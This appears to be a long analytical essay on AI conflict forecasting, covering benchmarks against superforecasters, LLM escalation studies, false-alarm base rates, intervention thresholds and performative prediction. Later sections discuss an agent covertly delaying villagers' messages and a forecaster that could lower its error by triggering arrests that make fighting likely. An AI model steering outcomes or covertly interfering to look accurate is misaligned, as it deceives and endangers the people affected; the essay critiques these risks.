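Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (April 2026) contains the most detailed objections. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but several of its points are hard to dismiss. The superforecasters answered many questions under severe time pressure, without working in teams or updating their forecasts. AI developers now know what kinds of dataset question to expect and can prepare for them. Some models also copied the market prices in their prompts. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

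Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a forecaster who pointed out that if developers make enough attempts, some system will eventually pass the human mark by chance. In February 2026, the median superforecaster in the same survey expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, and several systems had already matched the human mark by July.

Two of Good Judgment's April figures are now out of date because of that progress. In April the superforecasters led the best AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August they trailed 75.6 to 76.6, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026). Their index fell although their forecasts had not changed, because the scale depends on the whole pool of questions, which had become harder. Good Judgment had also noted that only one AI system remained above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard,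 which covers only dataset questions. In July, 17 systems were above them.

The objections about method still stand, and Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (July 2026) repeats them. It also argues that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really about statistics.

Metaculus's own tournaments avoid several of these problems. Ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots answer the same questions in the same season. The professionals have three days for each question and can discuss it with one another, while the bots can't see their forecasts. Metaculus then compares the two teams using this score, averaged over all questions:

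score = 100 × ln(b / p)

For a yes-or-no question, b is the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome, and p is the probability the professionals gave to it. A negative score means the professionals did better. The bots would score about −20 if they gave the actual outcome a 41% probability whenever the professionals gave it 50%.

| Season | Bots' average score | Statistically clear win for the professionals |
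|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The spring comparison used 99 questions, and Metaculus estimates that the bots' true score is between −4.87 and 2.37. A large advantage for the professionals, like the one seen in 2025, is therefore very unlikely. The summer results were even closer (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Individual professionals have done better against the bots than the team scores suggest, with nine of the ten beating every bot in spring and four of the ten doing so in summer.

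Adding weak bots to a team doesn't help. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in the summer, far worse than the best ten.

The results have persuaded some earlier doubters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that a year earlier he did not think AI systems were close to human performance, but now he does. He works with Preseen, a company that makes such systems. There is little reason left to doubt the general finding, but Metaculus's 99 questions range from Tesla's car deliveries to elections and nuclear risks, and are too few to show how accurate the bots are on any one subject.

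### Forecasting without a market price

Entrants on ForecastBench have help that the agent in the village case would not have. For each market question, they can see the price on the original platform ten days before the forecast is due. This price is a forecast, because a contract that pays $1 if an event happens trades at around 20 cents when traders think the chance is 20%.

Dominus tested whether the entrants improved on that price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price the entrants had seen. After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus found no entry that clearly did better. The correction matters because among several hundred forecasters with no special skill, a few will look good by luck.

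Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. Tested alone, each beat the price by a margin unlikely to arise by chance (p-values of 0.004 and 0.017). Dominus considers it fair to test these two without the correction because other people had already singled them out. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start, but less convincing for Cassi's system, which the Institute singled out because it already topped the same leaderboard.

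Weaker systems do much better when they can see the price. The Institute runs its own basic models, which lack the research tools of the best entries, both with and without the price. Dominus calculates that they score 68.1 on the index when they can see it and 51.5 when they can't, which is barely better than answering 50% every time. Submitting the price unchanged would score 70.93.

An earlier analysis by the company Vaticinus Research, *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), covered 25 rounds of ForecastBench. It found that superforecasters added information beyond the market price, while frontier LLMs added almost none.

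Good AI systems may do more than copy human forecasts. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots, and the bots still do as well, though they may find prices for similar questions elsewhere. But no one runs a prediction market on whether two villages will fight over a river path. An agent forecasting that kind of dispute would have to produce its estimate without a crowd's opinion to start from, and results on questions with a visible price are little evidence of how well it would do.

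### Tests on armed conflict

*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) tested two 2024 models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3, on 22 countries. The models had to predict whether deaths from fighting would rise above 130% of their recent level. In the main test, they received only the country's name and the dates, so they had to rely on what they learned in training.

Nemkova compared the AI models with a logistic regression, a simple statistical method that turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. The inputs didn't identify the country. They were eleven measures of the previous 30 days, such as the number of deaths and whether violence was increasing.

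The results are F1 scores, which combine precision with the true positive rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × true positive rate / (precision + true positive rate)

A forecaster gets a high F1 score only if it catches most of the escalations and gives few false warnings. A perfect score is 1. The 660 cases included 132 escalations.

| Forecaster | Information it received | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | Eleven measures of recent violence | 0.402 |
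| Llama 3.3 | Country and dates | 0.374 |
| GPT-4o | Country and dates | 0.333 |
| Always predict escalation | None | 0.333 |
| Llama 3.3 | The same, plus three monthly event counts | 0.252 |
| GPT-4o | The same, plus three monthly event counts | 0.168 |

GPT-4o did no better than always predicting escalation. GPT-4o and Llama both seemed to base their predictions on the country, regardless of the month. Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the seven countries with the least news coverage relative to their violence, including Somalia and Myanmar. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in all 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, and so missed the five escalations that occurred there.

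The comparison favours the regression because it had data on recent deaths and the language models did not. The added event counts don't make up for that, since they covered earlier months and left out the number of deaths. Still, the counts should not have made the language models' forecasts worse. They did, which suggests that these two models handled such figures badly.

*What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (Nemkova and Indukuri, 2026) tested the same models with much more information, including conflict statistics, economic indicators and the outputs of other forecasting models. In 310 cases from five countries, Llama scored 0.278 with a single attempt. It scored 0.379 when it first had to identify what made it uncertain, such as conflicting sources or thin evidence, and then received an instruction for that type of uncertainty. When the researchers chose the type at random instead, it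 scored 0.338, and the difference between 0.379 and 0.338 could easily be chance. Escalation occurred in 65 of the 310 cases, so always predicting it would have scored about 0.347, only slightly below Llama's best score.

These studies provide little evidence about current models, which are far more capable. They also mostly cover countries already at war. The regression itself was unreliable in the countries with the least coverage, where it caught 64% of escalations and 71% of its warnings were false.

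### Uneven news coverage

Nemkova attributes the failures partly to uneven news coverage. She counted English-language articles for each violent event or protest that ACLED recorded between 2020 and early 2026. Israel had about 64 articles per event, more than 200 times Myanmar's 0.29. A model trained on such text will have had far more material on some conflicts than on others.

Her results support this explanation less firmly than she suggests. Llama's F1 score in the least-covered countries (0.403) was about the same as the regression's (0.400) and higher than its score elsewhere. This is mainly because escalation was common in those countries, so always predicting escalation worked fairly well. Nemkova also could not inspect the models' training data, so she can't show that missing coverage caused the errors.

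The problem is probably still serious for the two villages. International newspapers may never have mentioned them, and the search that begins most AI forecasts would find nothing. The model would have to rely on its training data about farmers and herders in general, much as Llama seems to have relied on its training data about Somalia. The villagers' messages and payments might supply the missing information, but they are as untested with general-purpose models as in the older forecasts.

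Models can also misread local reports when they have them. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (Muki and Owolabi, 2026) tested how well small, freely available models classify events in Nigeria and Cameroon. Google's Gemma 3 wrongly labelled about 18% of battles between armed groups as attacks on civilians. Changing a few loaded words in a description could also change the label, in up to two-thirds of cases in Cameroon. Versions trained on African conflict data were far more accurate and mostly unaffected by such changes, but they still treated government forces more favourably than other armed groups. The larger models in today's best forecasting systems may make fewer of these mistakes.

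### Newer models and the war in Iran

The war that began in February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, let researchers test newer models on events outside their training data. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) chose 11 moments from the first days of the crisis. They gave the models only the news available at each moment and asked what would happen next, using 42 questions whose answers they could check later.

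Some models predicted escalation before the fighting started. They were more reliable on economics and logistics than on politics involving many actors with unclear intentions. At first they tended to predict a short war, but they moved away from that prediction as the war went on.

This would be a poor test of forecasting accuracy, and Li and colleagues don't present it as one. They chose the 11 moments after the events, knowing that each had mattered. That selection leaves out all the crises that did not escalate, so a model that tends to predict escalation will do well on it. Iran was also getting worldwide attention before the first strike, so the conflict was far from latent.

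RAND, an American think tank, has an AI system designed for this kind of problem, Integrated Strategic Forecasting (ISF). The system shares its name with a RAND planning method in which analysts imagine several possible futures, identify the early signs of each, and turn those signs into precise questions. Forecasters give each question a probability, and the analysts update the scenarios as the answers come in. The AI system presumably automates parts of this work.

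In May 2026 The Economist asked RAND to use ISF to estimate the chance that Iran's regime would collapse or be replaced by the end of the year. The estimate was 20%, higher than many experts would have said. The system had no classified information, and nobody at RAND checked the forecast's inputs or outputs, which they would normally do for a government client.

With less than four weeks of the year left, the regime is still in place. Azizi (2026) writes in *Tehran Games* that the supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, is consolidating his power, although he has not appeared in public since an airstrike injured him in February. The forecast event will probably not happen, but 20% could still be a good estimate, since events with a true probability of 20% fail to happen four times out of five. Judging ISF would require dozens of its forecasts recorded before the outcomes were known.

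### Conflicts nobody has asked about

Matching superforecasters' accuracy is good evidence that an AI system can weigh public information sensibly and assign a reasonable probability to a clear question. An aid agency could also run a language model every week on every pair of villages in a district, but it couldn't hire a team of superforecasters for each pair.

But these tests give models questions that people have already thought to ask. The agent in the village case has to work out for itself that it should ask about planting plans and a river path together. In April, Good Judgment wrote that no benchmark measured the skill of coming up with questions. In its own trials, AI systems wrote ambiguous questions and assumed data existed when it didn't. Newer models may be better at writing questions, but a high score on answering other people's questions would not show that.

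Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI now equals or beats the best humans on traditional questions, and argues that researchers must find out how quickly its accuracy declines on other kinds. One of his examples is the conditional forecast, which estimates how likely one event is if another happens first. An agent that plans to intervene needs such forecasts to compare the risk of fighting if it offers the bonus for early livestock sales with the risk if it does nothing.

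Superforecasters may also be a poor standard here, because nobody has shown that they can predict violence between villages that are at peace. An AI system could equal them and still be of little use. A simple, direct test would be for an aid agency to have the system record a forecast for every pair of villages it serves, then check the results a year later. The test would need a great many villages, because at the rate of ethnic clashes that Blair and colleagues found in Liberia, 1,000 pairs would produce only about 12 clashes a year.

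## How many warnings are false, and when acting on them still pays

Even a good forecast of a rare event produces mostly false alarms. In their 2016 article, Mueller and Rauh tested a model that used newspaper text to forecast the outbreak of civil war a year ahead. At one cutoff it caught almost 90% of the outbreaks and had a false positive rate of 20%. Civil war breaks out in about 2% of country-years, so in 1,000 country-years these rates would give roughly the following results:

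| | Civil war broke out | No outbreak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 18 | 196 | 214 |
| No warning | 2 | 784 | 786 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 214 warnings are right, a precision of about 8%, or one in 12. The general formula, with b as the base rate, is:

precision = (b × true positive rate) / (b × true positive rate + (1 − b) × false positive rate)

When b is 2%, the false positive rate applies to 98% of cases, so even a low rate produces many false alarms. Out of 1,000 country-years, 20 would have outbreaks and 980 would be peaceful. If the system caught 18 of the outbreaks, it could give only 18 false alarms for half its warnings to be right, a false positive rate of about 1.8%. If a higher cutoff meant that it caught only nine outbreaks, the rate would have to fall to about 0.9%.

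Clashes between villages may be even rarer. At the Liberian survey's rate of about 1.2% a year, there would be 12 clashes among 1,000 pairs of villages. A system with Mueller and Rauh's true and false positive rates would catch about 11 of them and give 198 false alarms, so about 5% of its warnings would be right. For 30% to be right, as the agent's estimate implies, the false positive rate would have to be about 2.6%.

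### Rates from continuing wars don't apply to new ones

Some published scores look much better than this because they measure incidence, which counts continuing wars as well as new ones. In PRIO's test before publication, the model correctly flagged 79% of conflicts and wrongly flagged 8.5% of cases without conflict. With about 15% of countries in conflict, about 62% of its warnings would have been right. If only 2% were in conflict, the same rates would make only 16% of warnings right. Even 16% is too high for new wars, because continuing wars account for most of the 79%.

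Scores for onset can mislead in a similar way. In the data for their 2021 paper, Mueller and Rauh found that almost 90% of outbreaks came within two years of the previous violence. Their full model had an AUC of 0.92 across all onsets, but so did a version that used only three facts: the number of months since the last death, since the last month with 50 deaths, and since the last month with 500. In countries that had been peaceful for ten years, those three facts alone gave an AUC of 0.53, hardly better than guessing. The newspaper text raised this to 0.79, with a margin of error from 0.71 to 0.86. That is a real achievement, but an agency that bought the system because of the 0.92 would find it less accurate in the long-peaceful countries where it hoped to act early.

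Like the entrants in the VIEWS competitions, models trained to minimise their overall error gain little from predicting rare outbreaks. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) suggests giving models a separate, large reward for catching outbreaks in quiet places.

Waiting until a war has started makes warnings more precise. Mueller and Rauh estimated in 2016 that it would reduce the interventions needed for each success from five to three. They considered this gain too small to justify the delay, since preventing further violence is much harder once people are fighting.

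### Why Mueller and Rauh would still act

Intervening can be worthwhile even when many warnings are false. In a 2022 journal article, Mueller and Rauh weigh the money wasted on false alarms against the damage from outbreaks that nobody tried to stop. They assume that each outbreak costs $100 billion and each month of intervention costs $1 billion, whether or not a conflict was coming. They consider two cases, one in which intervention prevents a quarter of the outbreaks and one in which it prevents only a twentieth.

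In the first case, acting on a correct warning saves $25 billion on average, so spending $1 billion is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 1/25, or 4%. In the second case, the average saving is $5 billion, so the risk has to be above 20%. Mueller and Rauh looked for the cheapest cutoffs using forecasts for 2005 to 2020 and got nearly the same answers, 4.7% and about 20%.

With the more effective intervention, the policymaker would have acted in about 25 countries a month. An outbreak would have been coming in 16% of those cases, compared with about 3% if the policymaker had chosen countries at random. The estimated saving over the whole period is $13 trillion, and a rough check gives a similar figure. Some 4,700 interventions would have cost $4.7 trillion, and about 750 of them would have been in countries where an outbreak was coming. Preventing a quarter of those outbreaks would have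 saved around $19 trillion, or about $14 trillion after subtracting the cost of the interventions. With the less effective intervention, the policymaker would have acted about ten times a month and saved $1 trillion.

The $100 billion figure is hard to defend. Mueller and Rauh call their assumptions relatively conservative and mention that the war in Syria cost $226 billion in lost output by the end of 2016. But in their data, one death is enough to count as an outbreak, and they count 2,112 outbreaks since 1989. At $100 billion each, the damage would total $211 trillion. Most of these outbreaks were far smaller than the war in Syria. If the average cost were $10 billion, the cutoff for the more effective intervention would rise from 4% to 40%, and far fewer warnings would justify the expense.

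The savings are also simulated. Mueller and Rauh made the forecasts retrospectively, although the model used only information from before each month it forecast. In *Introducing a Global Dataset on Conflict Forecasts and News Topics*, Mueller, Rauh and colleagues (2024) say that only the forecasts since July 2021, when their public website began, are true forecasts. The framework further assumes that neither the forecast nor the prospect of intervention changes the risk.

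### The conflict trap

A later model strengthens the case for acting early by including what happens after the first outbreak. In *The Urgency of Conflict Prevention*, Mueller, Rauh and colleagues (2024) sort countries into 12 stages of risk, from stable peace to intense violence, and estimate how often countries move between them. A country at very low risk has a 97% chance of still being there three months later. A country with high violence has to pass through a period of high risk before it can return to very low risk, and it may well relapse during that period, a pattern the researchers call the conflict trap.

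In the model, a policymaker can pay to make moves towards peace slightly more likely and moves towards war slightly less likely. Preventing one outbreak also avoids some of the later wars and the expensive interventions that would have come with them. In the central scenario, each dollar spent on prevention returns between $26 and $75 in countries without recent violence, and up to $103 in high-risk countries with recent violence. Mueller and colleagues conclude that getting the full benefit of early warning requires accepting false warnings. A false alarm wastes the cost of one intervention, while a missed outbreak can lead to decades of repeated fighting.

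Two related models support the same conclusion. *Dynamic Early Warning and Action Model*, prepared for the UK's foreign ministry, estimates that stronger prevention would save $26 billion a month, including $630 million for the UK. In *If You Only Have a Hammer*, Mueller, Rauh and colleagues (2024) estimate that using a forecast is worth more than 60% of GDP. They also find that policymakers have less reason to invest in prevention when they have good ways of calming a conflict later.

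Monnier and colleagues cite the $26 to $103 figures as evidence that prevention is a good investment, without mentioning how much the figures depend on assumptions. The central scenario assumes that policies work in 5% of cases and cost $3 per person per year, plus an amount that rises with the expected number of deaths. By comparison, one preventive policy that *The Urgency of Conflict Prevention* considers, improving government finances, would cost about $10 per person in Chad and $100 in Libya. The paper argues that prevention would be worthwhile even at over $200 per person, and that better public finances have other benefits.

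They also tried a pessimistic scenario, in which policies work only 2% of the time and intervening during a war costs more. Prevention still paid if they counted the effect of war on economic growth. When they left growth out, prevention was worth the expense at only four of the 12 stages, three of which mostly follow recent violence. The case for acting in places with no recent violence therefore relies heavily on the estimated damage to growth. The researchers say they want to illustrate the benefits of thinking ahead, not to calculate the true value of any specific intervention.

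### Counting harm to people who were never going to fight

Both frameworks assume that a false alarm costs only the money spent on the intervention. This is reasonable for a grant or training course. But if the agent in the village case holds back a message about a late payment, the sender may lose a sale or conclude that the other farmer is ignoring him. A more forceful step, such as arresting suspected troublemakers, can do much more harm to people who had no intention of fighting.

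A simple rule can include this harm. It uses five quantities:

- p is the risk of fighting if nobody acts.
- L is the loss if fighting breaks out.
- e is the share of outbreaks that the action averts.
- c is the cost of acting, which the agency pays every time.
- h is the harm the action does when no fighting was coming.

The expected benefit of acting is p × e × L. The expected cost is c + (1 − p) × h, because the harm h arises only when the alarm is false. Acting is worthwhile if

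peL > c + (1 − p)h

which is the same as

p > (c + h) / (eL + h)

If h is zero, the threshold is c/(eL), as in Mueller and Rauh's example. As an invented example, let L be 100 and c be 0.5, in the same units, and let e be 0.2.

| Harm when no fighting was coming (h) | Risk above which acting is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% |
| 1 | 7% |
| 5 | 22% |
| 20 | 51% |

If each false alarm does 5 units of harm, a twentieth of the loss from fighting, the threshold rises from 2.5% to 22%. The rise is this large because false alarms greatly outnumber correct warnings. Suppose a government acts on all 214 warnings in the first table. This averts a fifth of the 18 outbreaks, which saves 360 units, and costs 107. The net gain is 253 units if false alarms do no harm. But at 5 units each, the 196 false alarms do 980 units of harm, which turns the gain into a net loss of 727.

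The 30% forecast for the villages is not far above the 22% threshold. If the action averts a tenth of the outbreaks instead of a fifth, the threshold rises to 37%. The rule also assumes that the action doesn't harm people who really were about to fight, which is doubtful when it involves deceiving them. If they suffer the same harm as everyone else, the threshold becomes (c + h)/(eL), or 27.5%. An error of a few percentage points in the forecast could then reverse the decision, and the agent's forecast has no track record.

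### Are missed wars so much worse?

Supporters of early action can reply that war is so terrible that the harm from false alarms hardly matters. The rule partly supports them, since raising L from 100 to 1,000 lowers the threshold with a harm of 5 from 22% to under 3%.

This argument works well for steps that are cheap, open and easy to reverse. If the aid agency offers to help the two councils plan a new path to the river, they can say no. If it pays for a mediator whom nobody needs, it can stop paying. People who know about a measure can complain, so the agency learns of its mistakes. The harm stays small however many warnings are false, so a risk of 3% may be reason enough to act.

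Some false alarms also point to places where help would have been useful anyway. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) describes false positives in northeastern Nigeria after the armed group Boko Haram retreated in 2015. Fighting had declined, but the long-term risk had not, so money spent there might not have been wasted. Mueller and Rauh cite Lesotho in 2014, where their model showed a raised risk during a political crisis. There was gunfire in an alleged coup attempt, but UCDP recorded no outbreak, so the warning counted as false. Wannefors, Frank and Schincariol (2026) write in *The Straw that Broke the Camel's Back* that researchers have paid little attention to telling such near misses apart from real outbreaks.

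The argument is much weaker for coercive or deceptive steps, because these can cause the violence they are meant to prevent. Soldiers sent to a peaceful village may provoke a fight. So may the discovery that the phone service has been secretly holding back one side's messages. Suppose that acting on a false alarm has a probability k of starting a fight that would not otherwise have happened. The harm h is then at least kL, so it grows along with the loss from war. As L gets larger, the cost c becomes unimportant and the threshold approaches

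k / (e + k)

L no longer appears in this expression, so the threshold doesn't depend on how terrible the war would be. If the action averts 20% of the outbreaks that were coming and has a 2% chance of starting a fight where none was coming, the risk has to be above 9% for acting to do more good than harm. If the chance of starting a fight is 5%, the threshold is 20%. These numbers are invented too, but even the 9% threshold is above the 8% precision in the first table.

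Another easy mistake is to combine the probability of a small event with the harm from a large one. The agent's 30% is the risk of any fighting between the villages, and most such fights would kill few people or none. If L is the harm from a civil war, the matching probability is the much lower chance that this dispute leads to one.

### When people stop responding to warnings

False alarms can also make later warnings less effective, including correct ones. If officials or villagers respond half as often because the last few warnings came to nothing, e falls from 0.2 to 0.1. In the invented example, this doubles the threshold from 2.5% to 5%, even when the action does no direct harm.

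The best evidence on this effect comes from natural hazards. In a University of Washington experiment described by PreventionWeb, false alarms made people less willing to follow weather warnings. Some studies of real tornado and hurricane warnings have found a similar effect, and others have found none. A resident of the town of Carnation told Nautilus that after repeated false alarms from an emergency siren, she would wait to find out whether the next alarm was real, a delay that could be fatal with a fast-moving hazard.

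The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) reports that if the public understands why a false alarm happened, its response to the next warning usually does not decline. It also reports that warnings about hazards with a high share of false alarms lose some of their effect over time. Explanations probably help more with occasional errors than with a system that is wrong 11 times out of 12.

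Covert action avoids ordinary warning fatigue because the villagers never hear warnings they could learn to ignore. But the agency can't explain its mistakes to them without revealing what it has been doing, and if they find out some other way, they may stop trusting the phone service altogether.

Officials have further reasons to hesitate. Woocher (2008), in *The Effects of Cognitive Biases on Early Warning*, reviewed psychological research and argued that analysts will tend to overestimate risks, partly because imagining a war in detail makes it seem more likely. He expected policymakers to tend towards the opposite mistake, because they would rather risk a large loss later than accept a small but certain one now. They are also more likely to remember the wars that analysts missed than the ones that were averted. Woocher relied on general findings about human judgement and did not test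 them on warning staff, who he thought were probably less biased than most people.

Researchers disagree over whether officials ignore too many good warnings or receive too many poor ones. Monnier and colleagues blame "action aversion" rather than weak evidence, and attribute it to poor incentives and a low tolerance for risk. King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded* reports that a Professor Meyer asked whether researchers have exaggerated the quality of the warnings that governments ignored. Both sides have a point if only 8% of warnings are correct, because an official who ignores one will usually turn out to be right, but a cheap, harmless response to all of them could still have been the better policy.

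### Millions of small disputes

An AI system could watch far more disputes than any government office, and the number of false alarms would grow accordingly. *The Other Side of Bayes* (Shaywitz, 2026) gives a medical example. Suppose doctors screen 10,000 healthy people for a disease that one in 1,000 has, using a test that is right for 99% of people with the disease and 99% of people without it. About 110 people will test positive, and only ten of them will be ill.

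The same calculation applies to an agent that monitors 10 million disputes a year on a messaging service. If one in 1,000 would turn violent, an equally accurate agent would catch 9,900 of those 10,000 and raise 99,900 false alarms. With the rates from Mueller and Rauh's civil war forecast, it would catch 9,000 and raise about 2 million false alarms.

Frequent checking produces more false alarms. Suppose an AI system assesses each pair of villages every week and has a false positive rate of only 1% per check. If the errors are independent, a pair that stays peaceful all year has a 41% chance of at least one false alarm. Real errors would tend to affect the same villages repeatedly, so fewer pairs would receive a false alarm, but some would receive many. A false positive rate therefore means little unless the developer also reports how often the system checks.

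Automation also removes the main restraint on intervention in Mueller and Rauh's framework, its cost. In their example, a month of intervention costs $1 billion, so nobody would intervene everywhere. Delaying a message costs an agent almost nothing. With c near zero, the only remaining reason to hold back is h, the harm to the people involved. If a developer leaves h out of the calculation, the threshold falls to nearly zero, and the agent will interfere in almost every dispute with any risk at all.

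This harm can outweigh the benefit of intervening even when it is small, because most small disputes also cause only small losses. Suppose a fist fight counts as a loss of 1, and a hidden delay prevents a fifth of such fights but does 0.1 units of harm when no fight was coming. Even if the delay uses no resources, the chance of a fight has to be above 33% before the delay does more good than harm.

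One way to limit the total harm is to decide in advance how many false alerts are acceptable and set the cutoff to match. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) tested this approach on financial markets. With a target of half a false alert per year for each security, such as a company's shares, the model caught 11.5% of the events it was meant to predict. With a target of one it caught 24.1%, and with a target of two it caught 42.5%. The model actually produced 0.61, 1.03 and 1.64 false alerts per security per year, so it exceeded the strictest limit by the most. An aid agency could set a similar limit for each pair of villages, but a strict limit would mean missing most of the fights.

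Human reviewers could remove some of the remaining false alarms. Reviewing the roughly 110,000 warnings from the more accurate messaging agent at five minutes each would take about 9,000 hours a year, which is full-time work for around five people. A large company could easily afford that. But the reviewers would have to read private messages from about 100,000 disputes that were never going to turn violent, and that intrusion is a harm that should be counted in h.

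## How acting on a forecast changes what it predicts

Mueller and Rauh's calculation of when intervention is worthwhile leaves out any effect of the forecast itself on the risk of war. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, noted that predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit, but a rumour that a bank is insolvent can make it insolvent. In his example, a sound American bank fails in 1932 because enough depositors hear that it is failing and rush to withdraw their money.

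The sociologist Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it come true. Such beliefs are hard to correct because believers can cite the outcome as proof. For instance, white trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions because they saw them as strikebreakers. Exclusion left many of those workers with few other jobs, so they broke strikes. Merton argued that the exclusion came first, since strikebreaking by Black workers virtually disappeared in industries where unions had begun to admit them.

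In a footnote, Merton mentioned the opposite of a self-fulfilling prophecy, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour so that the predicted event doesn't happen. He cited his 1936 article on the unanticipated consequences of action for a general statement. Early-warning systems are meant to produce forecasts of this kind, also called self-negating forecasts. If the agent in the village case warns of a fight and its action prevents the fight, the forecast has served its purpose but will look wrong.

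### When a model learns from its own success

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent watches 100 pairs of villages, and 40 of them would fight within a year if nobody intervened. The agent acts whenever it estimates the risk at 30% or more, and its action prevents half the fights. At the end of each year, its developers retrain it on that year's results.

| Year | Estimated risk | Does the agent act? | Pairs that fight |
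|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Yes | 20 |
| 2 | 20% | No | 40 |
| 3 | 40% | Yes | 20 |
| 4 | 20% | No | 40 |

The first estimate correctly forecasts what would happen without action. But the retrained model is trained on data from a year when the agent acted everywhere, so its estimate is 20%. Because that is below the trigger, the agent stops acting and the fighting returns. Each time the model is retrained, it fits the latest data perfectly but is wrong about the next year.

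Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave a mathematical description of this problem. Ordinary machine learning assumes that a model's data come from a fixed source. In their framework the data depend on the model in use. If θ stands for the model's settings, D(θ) is the distribution of cases and outcomes that results when people act on that model's predictions. They measure the model's average error on the data it brings about, which they call its performative risk:

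PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z is drawn from D(θ)

Here Z is a case with its outcome, ℓ is the model's error on that case, and E is the average. A model is "performatively stable" if no other model would have a lower average error on the data that this one produces. Retraining on that data therefore returns the same model.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the error measure is smooth and sufficiently curved, as squared error is, and a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. The villages don't meet the last condition, because raising the estimate from 29.9% to 30% halves the fighting. No estimate can be stable there, because any estimate of 30% or more produces a rate of 20%, and any lower estimate produces a rate of 40%.

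More recent work avoids this problem by using several models instead of one. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a learner can reach stability no matter how the data respond to the model, as long as it updates as results come in and its average error ends up no worse than the best fixed model's would have been. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes the result as a stable mixture, in which the learner picks one of several models at random each time.

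In the village example, averaging the results of all past years is enough to make the estimate settle. After each year it would be 20%, 30%, 26.7%, 30%, 28%, 30% and so on, settling at 30%. But stability does not make this number useful, because the risk is never 30%. It is 20% in years when the agent acts and 40% in years when it doesn't. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), a review of the field, compares stable points to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces never give a reason to change it.

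### Why accuracy is the wrong goal

A developer might instead look for the model with the lowest performative risk, which Perdomo and colleagues call "performatively optimal". Their example of a biased coin shows that this model can differ from a stable one. Suppose the chance of heads is 70% plus a tenth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 72.2% is stable, because issuing it makes the chance of heads 72.2%. Yet a forecast of 75% has a slightly lower average squared error, even though the chance of heads is then 72.5%. The higher forecast makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds to it.

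The same incentive can be dangerous when the forecast is about people instead of coins. Suppose two villages have a 40% risk of fighting if left alone, and arresting several young men would raise that risk to 95%. A forecaster who reports 40% and leaves the villages alone will have an average squared error of 0.24, while one who reports 95% and triggers the arrests will have an error of about 0.05. A system rewarded only for accuracy would therefore score better by triggering the arrests and making a fight more likely.

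*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) found a related effect in experiments with models that receive their own prediction as an input, so that they can learn how it affects the outcome. When the researchers changed the rule for choosing predictions to favour one outcome, the model got perfect scores in regions where it had performed poorly. They warn that a model that maximises accuracy may prescribe too much or too little help, and that such models can deliberately steer outcomes.

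One proposed safeguard is to separate estimating what a prediction would cause from deciding whether to issue it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) treats each possible output as an intervention whose consequences the predictor can estimate. Those consequences do not affect its training objective, so training does not reward it for steering them. Such a predictor could truthfully answer that 40% of the villages will fight if the agent does nothing and 20% if it acts. The circular problem returns only when somebody has to choose a single number to publish.

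### A prevented fight looks like a false alarm

In the first year of the village example, the agent gave 100 warnings. Behind the recorded results are the following cases:

| | Fighting recorded | Peace recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Would have fought without action | 20 | 20 |
| Would have stayed at peace anyway | 0 | 60 |
| Total in the record | 20 | 80 |

Checking the warnings against events gives a precision of 20%, although 40% of them would have come true without the action. If the action had prevented every fight, the measured precision would be zero and the system would look worthless. An agency that wants to impress its donors can just as easily make the opposite error and count all 80 peaceful pairs as wars it prevented, because the record doesn't distinguish the 20 successes from the 60 false alarms.

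One remedy is to forecast what would happen without action and keep that forecast separate from any estimate of the action's effect. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems via Causal Domain Shift* (2024) points out that Perdomo and colleagues did not consider the case where nobody uses the model, so their framework can't define the effect of starting to use it. The paper adds that case. Under its assumptions, a forecast of the no-action outcome stays the same when developers retrain the model properly. The village model's forecast would stay at 40% every year, and the agent would keep acting.

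The difficulty is knowing what would have happened if the agent had not acted. Data from before the agent's arrival help, but they go out of date, and Bowlsby and colleagues found that the causes of instability shift over time. The agency should also keep a log that records each forecast before the outcome is known, what the agent did about it and when, and the cases in which it did nothing. A developer can then distinguish a year that would have been quiet anyway from one in which the agent prevented conflict. But if the agent acts on every warning, the log will not be enough, because it will contain no flagged villages that the agent left alone.

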